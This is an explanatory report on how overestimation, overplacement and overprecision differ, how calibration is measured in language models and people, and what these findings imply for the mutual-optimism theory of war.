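# Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in language models, and what they imply for the mutual optimism account of war

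## The three forms of overconfidence and the mutual optimism account of war

People are overconfident when they rate their performance more highly, or are surer of something, than the facts support. A student who expects a high mark is overconfident only if her mark is lower than she expected. Psychologists have used the word for at least three different errors: thinking you did better than you did, thinking you rank higher among other people than you do, and being surer of a belief than its accuracy warrants.

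Other fields also use the word "overconfidence". Computer scientists ask whether large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, report more confidence than their answers deserve. Historians and political scientists ask whether wars begin because leaders on both sides expect to win. The first question can bear on the second when a language model advises a government in a crisis or plays one side in a simulated crisis. However, the two fields often mean different errors by "overconfidence", and findings from one apply to the other only when they mean the same error.

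### Three errors on one quiz

This report follows the terminology of *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008). Moore and Healy searched a database of psychology papers and sorted the empirical studies of overconfidence by what each measured. Roughly 64% dealt with overestimation, 5% with overplacement and 31% with overprecision, and researchers routinely assumed that all three had the same psychological causes. Moore and Healy argued that the three are distinct. A quiz of ten questions, scored from 0 to 10, illustrates the difference.

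*Overestimation* is believing that your performance, ability or chance of success is higher than it is. A student who thinks she got five questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. Overestimation equals the estimated score minus the actual score, here 5 − 3 = 2, and a negative result means underestimation.

*Overplacement* is believing you stand higher relative to others than you do, and its reverse is underplacement. Measuring it takes two beliefs and two facts:

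overplacement = (own believed score − other's believed score) − (own actual score − other's actual score)

The second bracket corrects for the fact that some people really are better than others. A student who thinks she beat a classmate by three points, and did, has made no mistake. Surveys in which most people rate themselves above the median lack this correction. Since a majority cannot be above the median, some of those people must be wrong, but the surveys cannot be used to identify which ones.

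*Overprecision* is holding a belief with more certainty than its accuracy warrants. A researcher can measure it by asking for a belief distribution, which gives a probability for each of the eleven possible scores. Suppose a student puts 10% on a score of 5, 80% on 6 and 10% on 7. This distribution has a standard deviation of less than half a point. If her actual scores on quizzes where she answers like this range from 3 to 9, the distribution is far too narrow, even if those scores average exactly 6.

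Each error can occur without the others. In the table below, three hypothetical students each estimate their own score and a classmate's, and give a range that they are 90% sure contains their own score.

| Student | Own score: believed, actual | Classmate's score: believed, actual | 90% range | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 2 to 8 | +2 | 0 |
| Ben | 8, 8 | 6, 8 | 6 to 10 | 0 | +2 |
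| Chloe | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | 2 to 4 | −4 | 0 |

Ana thinks the quiz went better than it did, for her classmate as much as for herself, so she overestimates without overplacing. Her wide range also contains her true score. Ben knows exactly how he did and goes wrong only about the other person. Chloe is the odd case, because everyday speech would never call her overconfident: she is sure she failed, and she passed. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use much the same example to show that excessive certainty can go with too low an opinion of oneself. (One bad range is weak evidence against Chloe, of course. Honest 90% ranges miss one time in ten, and it would take a run of quizzes to show that hers miss more often than that.)

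People can also make more than one of these errors at once, sometimes in opposite directions. In Moore and Healy's experiment, hard quizzes made students overestimate their scores but underplace themselves relative to other students.

### Calibration and coverage

Researchers can detect overconfidence only across many judgments, and they have two standard ways of combining those judgments. One applies to *item confidence*, the stated probability that a particular answer is correct. Item confidence has good *calibration* when it matches how often the answers are right. In an example from *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025), someone who reports 75% confidence over a run of questions should get 75% of them right. In symbols, with *Y* = 1 for a correct answer and *c* for the confidence, Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for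 every level *p* that the respondent uses.

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Because the gaps are absolute, the error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 70% right. Its calibration error is 10 percentage points, but its average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, so the signed gap, which most papers report as "overconfidence", is zero.

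Confidence can be perfectly calibrated without showing which answers to trust. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a respondent who gets 70% of questions right and says "70%" every time. Psychologists therefore separately measure sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In data that Steyvers and Peters show for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model was still overconfident on the same questions.

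The corresponding measure for ranges is *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value, which is compared with the stated confidence level. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, people's 90% intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile typically contained the true value less than half the time. Coverage can fall short because the intervals are too narrow or because they are in the wrong place, but either way the person was more confident than they had reason to be. Coverage can also be gamed, since a student who always gives the full range of 0 to 10 will always include the true value.

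### Why item confidence cannot tell two of the errors apart

Moore and Healy found that about 74% of studies of overestimation, and nearly half of all the empirical studies they counted, measured item confidence. In a classic 1977 experiment using this method, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely they were, from 50% to 100%, to have answered correctly. People were more confident than they were accurate, but this could reflect either overestimation or overprecision.

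On a single question, there is no difference between overestimation and overprecision. The score can only be 1 or 0, so the probability *p* of being right determines both the expected score, *p*, and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*). Above one half, any increase in *p* raises the expected score and narrows the distribution. A respondent who says 90% and is right 70% of the time overestimates her expected score by 0.2, and her belief has a variance of 0.09 when it should be 0.21. Chloe's error cannot occur in this format. If she were too sure that "precious stone" was wrong, she would be too sure that absinthe is a liqueur, and would have chosen that answer instead.

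Overprecision and overestimation are slightly easier to separate when questions have many possible answers. A respondent could assign 5% confidence to an answer and be right 30% of the time, which would combine too much certainty with underestimation. But averaging confidence minus accuracy would show only underconfidence and hide the excess certainty.

A probability distribution over the eleven possible quiz scores separates overestimation from overprecision, because it can move up or down without getting narrower. Michael and colleagues, including Don Moore, recommend asking language models to estimate their score on a whole test and then to say how certain they are of that estimate. Their own study instead measured confidence on individual questions, in eleven models from 2024 and 2025, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models reported 88% confidence on average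 and answered 79% of the questions correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that this nine-point gap "perfectly" confounds overestimation with overprecision. Other papers describe such a gap as only one of the two. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that five models overestimated the probability of being correct by between 20% and 60%, but the same result could equally be called overprecision.

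Nearly everyone in the field measures confidence question by question, partly because of the material available. Lin and colleagues find that most research on uncertainty in language models still concerns single questions with single answers. Datasets of such questions come with an answer key, and asking for a confidence rating on each question takes almost no extra work. Users also want that rating when deciding whether to rely on a reply. A test of placement needs someone to compare the model with, and a test of precision needs numerical quantities or whole-test scores. The field also has no agreed standard that would lead researchers to use these harder designs. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, report little consensus on how to define or assess a model's judgment of its own performance.

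### How researchers read confidence from a language model

Talk of what a model "believes" is shorthand for a number that some fixed procedure yields, and there are several procedures in use.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to write an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. This works with any model that returns text.

A second way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it computes for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For a longer answer, the researcher has to combine the probabilities of its tokens into one score. In a variant called P(True), the model answers, the researcher asks it in a second prompt whether that answer is true, and the researcher then compares the probabilities of "true" and "false".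 Companies do not always release these probabilities, and Michael and colleagues could not obtain them for OpenAI's o3 or for the DeepSeek models.

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses a typical set-up. It collects a stated probability along with the answer, then P(True) from a second call, then three further answers to the same question. If two of the three match the original, the agreement score is 0.67. More samples take more compute, and someone must decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

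These procedures do not agree well. Steyvers and Peters conclude from earlier studies that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated numbers do. Michael and colleagues found stated numbers slightly better calibrated, and token probabilities generally higher, in the three models where they could compare the two. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, offer a reason why such comparisons conflict. They tested five small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. They held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. That probability averaged 0.15 after a bare question, falling below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced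 the answer, above accuracy in all 20. The same answers thus looked underconfident or overconfident depending on the preceding text, which some papers do not report.

A claim that a model "is overconfident" should include the procedure used to measure its confidence. Stated numbers depend on the wording of the prompt and may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. One advantage of stated numbers for questions about war is that a person taking a model's advice would see them but not the token probabilities. The confound comes from what the prompt asks about, since a researcher can request a stated number for a total score, a range or a rank as easily as for a single answer.

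### War as a disagreement about strength

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey published *The Causes of War* in 1973, after studying the international wars fought since 1700. Jane Takes On History's *Why Do We Have Wars Part II* (2022) quotes his central claim that war starts when "two nations disagree on their relative strength". A review from the Hoover Institution highlights his argument that a diplomatic crisis turns into a war because the rivals hold conflicting estimates of their bargaining power. If both governments agreed on who would win, the likely loser would have reason to give way before fighting began.

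In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the 2025 fourth edition of Blainey's book, Lehmann quotes Blainey's verdict that most nations went to war with "an unjustified degree of optimism", each leader expecting to win when both could not. Lehmann's example is Vladimir Putin's expectation in 2022 that the invasion of Ukraine would be over in weeks. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's summary of *Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera lists five conditions that make war more likely and thinks that only one of them, false optimism about the outcome, still occurs often.

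Political scientists use the term *mutual optimism* when two rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. If one government gives itself a 70% chance and its enemy gives itself 60%, the total is 130%, and at least one of them is wrong. One government's error can be enough. If the odds are even and one side correctly estimates its chances at 50%, the sum still exceeds one when the other side estimates 70%. Defeat alone is poor evidence of the error, since a state can judge its chances correctly and still lose. Because both sides lose something by fighting, they may still be able to reach a settlement when the sum is only slightly above one.

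The sum depends on how each side compares itself with the other, so the kind of overconfidence matters. Suppose a general staff thinks its army is a fifth stronger than it is and makes the same mistake about the enemy's. Like Ana, it has overestimated its own forces, but its view of who would win may be quite accurate. A staff that, like Ben, judges its own army correctly but underrates the enemy's will expect to win wars that it has an even chance of losing. Overestimation and overplacement overlap here, because Moore and Healy's definition of overestimation includes one's chance of success, and success in war means beating an opponent. An inflated estimate of the chance of victory therefore counts as overestimation even when it comes from overplacement.

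Overprecision can make a government too sure of winning or too sure of losing. A government that thinks itself slightly stronger, and is far too sure of it, will treat a near-even contest as an almost certain win. When two such governments face each other, small errors about their relative strength are enough to produce mutual optimism. A government with Chloe's certainty that it would lose will concede instead, perhaps needlessly. Michael and colleagues found a nine-point gap, averaged over tests that ranged from science trivia to logic puzzles and lifespan estimates. That gap is compatible with any of these cases, because none of the questions involved a model comparing itself with a rival.

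## Theory: why overestimation and overplacement move in opposite directions

Students in Moore and Healy's experiment overestimated their scores on hard quizzes but underplaced themselves, and on easy quizzes they underestimated their scores but overplaced themselves. Moore and Healy attribute this pattern to the information people have after finishing a quiz, which is imperfect about their own scores and even worse about anyone else's. Vanity cannot explain the pattern, because it would raise a student's estimates of both her score and her standing.

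### The theory in symbols

A score in this theory has two parts. One is the general ease of the quiz, *S*, which is the average score of everyone who takes it. The other, *L*, is personal, and covers whatever skill or luck puts one student above or below that average. A student who has just put down her pen does not know her score, but she has a gut feeling about it. The theory treats this feeling as a signal, equal to her true score plus a random error *E*:

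true score = *S* + *L*

signal = *S* + *L* + *E*

Before the quiz, she expects an average score of *m* and has no reason to think she is better or worse than other people. She also knows how much each part varies (the variances *vS*, *vL* and *vE*). The three parts are independent, and each follows a bell curve.

Now suppose her signal is *y*. The surprise, *y* − *m*, could come from an easy quiz, from her own skill or luck, or from a misleading gut feeling, and she cannot tell which. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, has a simple answer under these assumptions: divide the surprise among the three parts in proportion to their variances. Her own score includes the first two parts. Another student's score shares only the ease of the quiz with hers, so

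expected own score = *m* + (*y* − *m*) × (*vS* + *vL*) / (*vS* + *vL* + *vE*)

expected score of another = *m* + (*y* − *m*) × *vS* / (*vS* + *vL* + *vE*)

Each estimate is a weighted average of the prior expectation *m* and the signal *y*. The weight on the prior is *vE*/(*vS* + *vL* + *vE*) for her own score and (*vL* + *vE*)/(*vS* + *vL* + *vE*) for someone else's. As long as people differ at all, the second weight is larger, so her estimate of someone else's score stays closer to what she expected before the quiz than her estimate of her own does. Statisticians use the term "regression" for this pull towards an expected value.

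(The online copy of the 2008 article appears to print the second weight where the first belongs. With that weight, a student whose signal contained no error would still misjudge her own score, which contradicts the article's own discussion of that case.)

### A worked example

Before a ten-question quiz, a student expects that she and a classmate will each score 5. The variances are *vS* = 3 for the quiz's ease, *vL* = 1 for her own performance and *vE* = 1 for error in her gut feeling. She comes away feeling that she got 9. She divides the four extra points in proportion to the variances, attributing 2.4 to an easy quiz, 0.8 to herself and 0.8 to error. She therefore expects 5 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 8.2 for herself and 5 + 2.4 = 7.4 for the classmate. If she comes away feeling that she got 1, the same arithmetic gives 1.8 for herself and 2.6 for the classmate.

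The table shows what a researcher would record if the students' signals were right on average and everyone in the class actually scored 9, or everyone scored 1.

| Everyone's true score | Expected own score | Expected score of another | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.2 | 7.4 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

On the easy quiz, the student underestimates her score and overplaces herself, and on the hard quiz she does the opposite. Her estimation error is the part of the surprise she attributes to a misleading gut feeling, and her placement error is the part she attributes to herself. The two errors are the same size here only because *vL* and *vE* are equal.

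A student who learns her own score can still overplace herself. If the student who scored 9 sees her mark, *vE* drops to zero, but she still has to guess how much of her success came from an easy quiz. She now expects a classmate to have scored 8, so her overplacement rises from 0.8 to 1.

The student reasons correctly at every step, so "error" is an awkward word for the result. Her estimates are right on average across all the hard and easy quizzes she might have taken. They look biased because the researcher selected quizzes on which everyone did unusually well or badly, and the student did not know which kind she had. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) argues that calibration studies therefore use the wrong benchmark, and that researchers should first work out how far a rational person would depart from calibration on the test, then compare people with that prediction.

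The theory also applies outside quizzes. Moore and Healy cite findings that women overestimate their chance of getting breast cancer but think they are at less risk than other women. Avoiding a rare disease counts as an easy task because most people succeed at it. They also cite a contest on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon, in which students on average gave themselves a 6% chance of beating a fellow student. Two such students' estimates would add up to 12%, the opposite of mutual optimism.

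### The quiz experiment

Moore and Healy recruited 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University, each of whom took 18 ten-question quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before every quiz, the students assigned a probability to each possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They did this again after finishing the quiz but before seeing the answers. They then marked their own work, revised their probabilities for the other person's score, and saw both scores. Students could earn $25 for ranking high on a quiz and up to $2 for each set of probabilities, under a payment rule that rewards honest answers.

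The table combines the errors reported in that article with average beliefs from *Bayesian Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy's shorter account of the experiment.

| Quiz | Own score: expected before, expected after, actual | Other's score: expected before, expected after | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.16, 8.64, 8.86 | 5.15, 8.26 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.30, 5.93, 5.92 | 5.34, 6.15 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
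| Hard | 5.63, 1.50, 0.71 | 5.58, 2.95 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

All four predicted errors appeared. Before the quizzes, the students expected to do no better than the other person, even though the advertisement had probably attracted people who liked trivia. Their later overplacement on easy quizzes therefore came from taking the quiz. The placement error persisted after students marked their own papers. On the hard quizzes, their scores averaged 0.71, but they still expected the other person to have scored 2.35 on average.

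The theory fits the details of the data less well. If the prior had a single fixed weight, errors on hard and easy quizzes should be about the same size, since scores on both were roughly four points from what the students expected. But based on the averages in the table, the prior had a weight of about 6% in students' estimates of their own scores on easy quizzes and 16% on hard ones. Moore and Healy suggest that people know more about how they did on an easy quiz. For example, anyone who can name the capital of the United States knows that their answer is right. The students also used the quiz itself to judge how hard other people would find it, which is evidence the basic theory doesn't allow for.

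The students saw the true scores after every quiz, but practice did not help much. The size of their estimation errors varied somewhat over the 18 rounds without steadily declining, and their placement errors did not change significantly. The theory would predict this if the students were already making good use of poor information.

Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of −.64, but within a single quiz the correlation averaged +.29. Both measures include a student's believed score minus her actual score, so a student who exaggerates her score raises both. Krueger and Heck, in *The End of Overconfidence*, reproduced the reversal with 5,000 simulated cases containing only imperfect, positively correlated estimates. The correlation was +.25 over all cases and −.98 after they averaged the estimates at each level of true score. (Their measure of overplacement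 does not correct for real differences.) The two errors could therefore be positively correlated when a study compares several language models on one test and negatively correlated when a study compares one model's results on several tests.

### Other explanations of the hard–easy effect

Psychologists knew half of this pattern long before 2008 as the hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. They had usually measured it by asking people how confident they were in each answer. Moore and Healy credit Erev, Wallsten and Budescu with showing in 1994 that random error in people's estimates is enough to produce the effect. For example, a student who got nothing right can only misjudge her score by overestimating it, and the reverse is true if she got everything right.

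A second group of psychologists attributed overconfidence to the choice of questions. If researchers prefer questions with surprising answers, people who are well calibrated on ordinary questions will look overconfident. Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 1991 that researchers should draw questions at random from a familiar category, and overconfidence does shrink when they do. This also fits Moore and Healy's theory, since a random draw includes easy questions and people judge themselves more accurately on familiar topics.

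Neither explanation covers placement. The leading account of placement errors held that people asked to compare themselves with others think mostly about themselves, so they turn "I did badly" into "I did worse than they did". This may well happen when a researcher asks for a direct comparison, but the students in the experiment estimated their own and others' performance separately, and the researchers subtracted one estimate from the other. The regression theory does not explain why direct questions tend to produce larger placement errors than separate estimates do, or why people's predictions of their own performance fall as the day of a test approaches.

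### How most people can rationally rate themselves above the median

Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, extend the defence of rational students. They show that when most people in a survey place themselves above the median, all of them may be reasoning correctly, including those who are actually below it. Such surveys had long been used as evidence of overconfidence.

Suppose that half of a class is strong and half is weak, and that no student knows which half she is in. The class takes an easy test that strong students always pass and weak students pass half the time. 75% of the class pass, and two thirds of those who pass are strong. Each student who passes is therefore right to think that she is probably in the top half, so 75% of the class rate themselves above the median. On a hard test that strong students pass half the time and weak students never pass, 75% fail,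 and each of them is right to think that she is probably in the bottom half. The share who rate themselves above the median can be even higher than 75%. If weak students passed the easy test 98% of the time, 99% of the class would pass, and each student who passed would have a 50.5% chance of being strong.

A count of people who rate themselves above the median therefore cannot show overplacement, however large the majority, but the probabilities they state can. If the students in a class are rational, their stated chances of being in the top half must average 50%. This holds on the easy test, where three quarters of the students put their chance at two thirds and the rest put theirs at zero. If three quarters of the class each said 80%, the average would be at least 60%, so some of them would be overstating their chances.

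Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) ran two experiments with tests that take account of this argument, and found more overplacement than a rational population interested only in money could produce. The experiments do not rule out that some people enjoy betting on themselves. Both used easy quizzes, so they do not show whether underplacement on hard quizzes also exceeds what is rational. Still, they suggest that regression explains the direction of placement errors better than their full size.

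### Overprecision needs a separate explanation

The students were also too sure of their estimates. For each set of probabilities, Moore and Healy took the range of scores whose total probability was closest to 90%. The students gave these ranges an average probability of 90.5%, but the ranges contained the true score 73.1% of the time. That share was 55.1% before the quiz, when students knew least, and 85.6% just after it. The students had some sense of their own ignorance, because those with the widest ranges also made the largest errors. But the ranges were too narrow at every level of difficulty, both for the students' own scores and for other people's.

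The theory does not predict overprecision, because it assumes that the student knows how reliable her signal is. In the worked example, her belief about her own score after a signal of 9 has a variance of 0.8, which gives a 90% range of 6.7 to 9.7. Her 90% range for a classmate's score is wider, from 5.0 to 9.8. If she has the three variances right, each range will contain the true score 90% of the time over many quizzes.

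Overprecision appears when she has one of these variances wrong. Suppose she thinks the variance of the error in her gut feeling is 0.25 when it is really 1. Her 90% ranges for her own score will then contain the truth only about 60% of the time. She also trusts her gut feeling almost completely, so when everyone scores 9, her underestimation shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.2. Moore and Healy write that overprecision reduces both of the other errors, but in this case her overplacement grows slightly, from 0.8 to 0.9. It would shrink if she instead set *vL* too low and so was too sure that people score alike. Moore and Healy's data fit this second case, since students who gave narrower ranges for the other person made smaller placement errors.

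None of this explains why anyone would trust a signal too much, and Moore and Healy admit that their theory has "little to say" about when overprecision should occur. Krueger and Heck again propose regression, arguing that 90% ranges come out too narrow because 90% is an extreme claim, and that 50% ranges should come out too wide. The quiz data count against this, since Moore and Healy still found overprecision when they repeated their analysis with ranges of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Overprecision also appears when people aren't asked for ranges. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Mannes and Moore (2013) penalized guesses that were too high more than guesses that were too low, or the reverse. People shifted their guesses in the safer direction, but by less than their actual knowledge warranted.

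Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, argues instead that people are too sure because they neglect the ways they could be wrong. Someone estimating the length of the Nile may allow for a slightly faulty memory, but not for having remembered the length of another river or mistaken a figure in miles for one in kilometres. It is hard to consider every way to be wrong, and the ones people overlook do not widen the range they give. This would explain why the form of the question matters so much, since some forms show respondents the possibilities they neglect. Krueger and Heck report from Moore's work that training people to draw histograms, which require a probability for every outcome, reduces overprecision.

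This argument doesn't depend on vanity or anything else specific to humans, so Moore extends it to artificial agents. *Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans* reports his group's tests of four image-recognition systems, from Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Google, on 1,208 new photographs of household objects. Among labels with a stated confidence of at least 80%, the systems averaged 90% confidence and 63% accuracy, while people averaged 94% confidence and 70% accuracy.

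This is weaker support than it looks. Across all their labels, the systems averaged 46% confidence and 44% accuracy, so their confidence was nearly right overall, though far too high at the top of the scale. Random error in the confidence scores could produce this pattern by itself. The test also measured item confidence, which cannot separate overprecision from overestimation. Neglect of possible errors is a plausible cause of overprecision, but "being wrong and not knowing it" comes close to describing overprecision rather than explaining it. The theory is easier to test where it predicts that changing the question, such as by listing the alternatives, will widen people's ranges.

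### What the theory predicts for a language model

The regression theory requires only a prior expectation, a noisy signal and a sensible way of combining the two. A language model that had all three, and knew more about its own performance than about anyone else's, should behave like the students. It should overestimate its score and rank itself too low on tests that are harder than it expected, and do the reverse on tests that are easier. Its estimates of other test-takers' scores should stay closer to its prior expectation than its estimates of its own. Telling the model its score should remove the error in its score estimate but not the error in its ranking. The theory makes no prediction about the width of the model's ranges, while Moore's account implies that they will be too narrow on both hard and easy tests.

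It is doubtful that a language model knows more about itself than about others, as the theory assumes. A student can remember getting stuck on a question, but a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote before it existed, which contains far more about how people perform than about how that particular model will. The model's token probabilities carry some information about which answers are right, but it may not use that information when it states an estimate. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a 2025 paper, compared people with ChatGPT, Gemini and two Claude models. It found that the language models tended to be more consistently overconfident than people after finishing a task, when useful information about their performance should have helped them.

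The placement prediction changes without this assumption. The next table uses the same numbers as the worked example and changes only what the signal is about.

| What the signal is about | Everyone scores 9: overestimation, overplacement | Everyone scores 1: overestimation, overplacement |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | −0.8, +0.8 | +0.8, −0.8 |
| General ease of the quiz | −1.0, 0 | +1.0, 0 |
| The other's score | −1.6, −0.8 | +1.6, +0.8 |

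The hard–easy effect in estimation appears in every row, so finding it in a language model would not show that the model has any information about itself. The cases differ in placement. A model that can estimate only how hard the questions are will predict equal scores for everyone, and will make no placement error when the scores are equal. A model with more information about its rivals than about itself will both overestimate its score and overplace itself on hard tests. This combination would favour mutual optimism in a hard contest.

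A fair test of the theory also needs a language model's prediction of its score before it sees the questions. "Hard" in this theory means harder than expected, so a quiz on which a model scores 60% is hard if it predicted 90% and easy if it predicted 30%. If a model overestimates its score on every quiz, its signals may run too high, which regression cannot explain, or it may only have predicted high scores beforehand. Moore and Healy could distinguish between these explanations because they asked their students to estimate their scores before showing them the quiz.

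## Human quiz experiments repeated with language models

Several research groups have given language models the kind of test that Moore and Healy gave their students, and some also gave people the same questions. Many of these experiments measure item confidence, which cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Only the experiments that collect estimates of the total score measure overestimation by itself. Depending on the experiment, models appear far more overconfident than people, about as overconfident, or closer to the truth.

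### Newly written questions

Sun and colleagues wanted questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and had a program combine them by logical rules. For example, the program could use the fact that Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami to derive that Murakami was influenced by Brautigan. GPT-4o then turned these statements into 10,000 questions beginning "Is it true that". Five models answered them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, and two small Llama models from Meta. Each model reasoned step by step, chose yes or no, and stated the probability that its answer was correct.

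In January 2025 the researchers asked people online 2,000 of the questions, with each person answering ten. The payment rule rewarded people for reporting their confidence honestly. The table compares 545 of these people with the models on the same 2,000 questions.

| | Correct | Stated confidence | Gap in points | Fitted accuracy at 100% confidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | +4 | 81% | 0.52 |
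| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | +60 | 42% | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | +26 | 84% | 2.65 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | +15 | 92% | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62% | 85% | +24 | 84% | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 62% | 95% | +33 | 64% | 0.42 |

Four of the five models stated about 95% confidence, although their accuracy ranged from 35% to 81%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore varies among them mostly because their accuracy varies. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance, so something about the questions must have systematically misled it, and its 60-point gap is a poor guide to how overconfident it is elsewhere.

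The human figure leaves out 43 people who, on at least half of their questions, gave confidence below 50%, which makes no sense when there are only two answers. Including them would lower average confidence by about 1.5 points and make the human gap even smaller.

The slope in the last column is the number of points by which accuracy falls when stated confidence falls by one point. A well-calibrated respondent would have a slope of 1. When GPT-4o was 100% confident, it was right about 84% of the time, a gap of 16 points. At 90% confidence, its fitted accuracy is 26 points lower, at about 58%, so the gap doubles to about 32 points. People were similarly overconfident at 100%, with a gap of 19 points, but their gap shrinks to about 14 points at 90%. When people said an answer was a coin toss, they were right 54% of the time, so they were slightly underconfident.

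Sun and colleagues interpret the steep slopes as a strong form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the idea that people who know little about a subject are also poor at noticing how little they know. A person who sees the name of a Roman emperor may remember that she never learned much Roman history, but the researchers argue that a language model has no comparable way to tell what was missing from its training data.

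GPT-4o's stated confidence varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of about 6 points compared with 20, but it was slightly more informative. It explained 9% of the variation in whether answers were right, compared with 5% for people. Random error in confidence ratings pushes the slope of accuracy on confidence below 1, as it may have done for people. GPT-4o's slope was well above 1, which suggests that its ratings stayed too close to a habitual figure of about 95% and did not fall far enough on hard questions. A user who learned that "90%" from GPT-4o means little better than even odds could still make use of it. Llama 3.2 had a slope close to the human one, but its confidence explained only 0.3% of the variation, so it was nearly useless for predicting whether an answer was right.

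Sun and colleagues also asked each model for the probability that its facts were right and the probability that its reasoning was right. The product of the two is lower than the model's stated confidence in its answer. Over all 10,000 questions, using the product would cut GPT-4o's gap from 30 points to 24 and o1's from 22 to 17. They see the higher stated confidence as a sign of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. But a yes/no answer can be right by luck when the facts or reasoning behind it are wrong, so the probability that it is right can exceed the product without any fallacy.

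A second experiment measured how seeing a model's answers affects people's accuracy and overconfidence. The 1,161 participants first answered on their own, and most of them then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 and could revise theirs. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 points and their overconfidence by 4.2 points. Seeing the model's stated confidence as well raised accuracy by 7.1 points and overconfidence by 7.6. The results were worst when the person was unsure and the model's confidence was 90% or lower. In those cases, seeing the model's answer slightly reduced accuracy and raised overconfidence by about 19 points, or 23 when people also saw the model's confidence. Questions about who would win a war probably belong in this group, since neither a leader nor a model has much evidence about the outcome.

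### Difficulty and the lifespan test

Michael and colleagues tested eleven language models, but no people, and found the hard–easy effect. The models were nine points overconfident on average. Across six sets of questions, they tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, which were hard for them, and underconfident on reading comprehension and science trivia, which were easy.

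Difficulty depends on the model as much as on the test. On the same 86 logic puzzles, GPT-4o got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%, making it overconfident by 50 points. OpenAI's o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, got 97% right with an average confidence of 82%, making it underconfident by 15 points. o3 was underconfident on four of the six sets, including reading comprehension, where it got 98% right with an average confidence of 76%.

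These sets differ in topic and format as well as difficulty, so the researchers designed LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty varies. Each question gives the sex of an American and an age that the person has reached. The model guesses the person's age at death, then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The question gets easier as this range widens.

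Nobody needs to wait for a death to score the guess. For a guess of *k* years and a radius of *r*, official US life tables give the true probability of success:

P(*k* − *r* ≤ age at death ≤ *k* + *r*) = sum of *S*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ over every age *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*

Here *S*ᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age *i*, given their sex and the age they have already reached, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Scoring against a known probability removes the effect of luck in individual outcomes. It also makes it possible to calculate the best possible score, which averages 56.8% over the whole test.

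At the one-year radius, the models' average reported confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. At the 20-year radius, their average reported confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

LifeEval comes close to measuring precision. The model states its confidence in a fixed range, rather than supplying a range for a fixed confidence level as in a standard interval test. A single question cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, but answers at four radii show how the model spreads its probability around a single guess.

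A rough calculation, which pools many ages and models, shows that the models' answers are inconsistent. If a model's belief about the age at death followed a bell curve centred on its guess, 34.2% confidence at the narrowest radius would imply a standard deviation of about three and a half years, and 80.5% at the widest would imply about 16 years. The life tables imply about 12 years in both cases, so the models look overprecise at the narrowest radius and underprecise at the widest. The simplest explanation is that their stated confidence responds too little to the radius, much as GPT-4o's responded too little to the difficulty of Sun and colleagues' questions.

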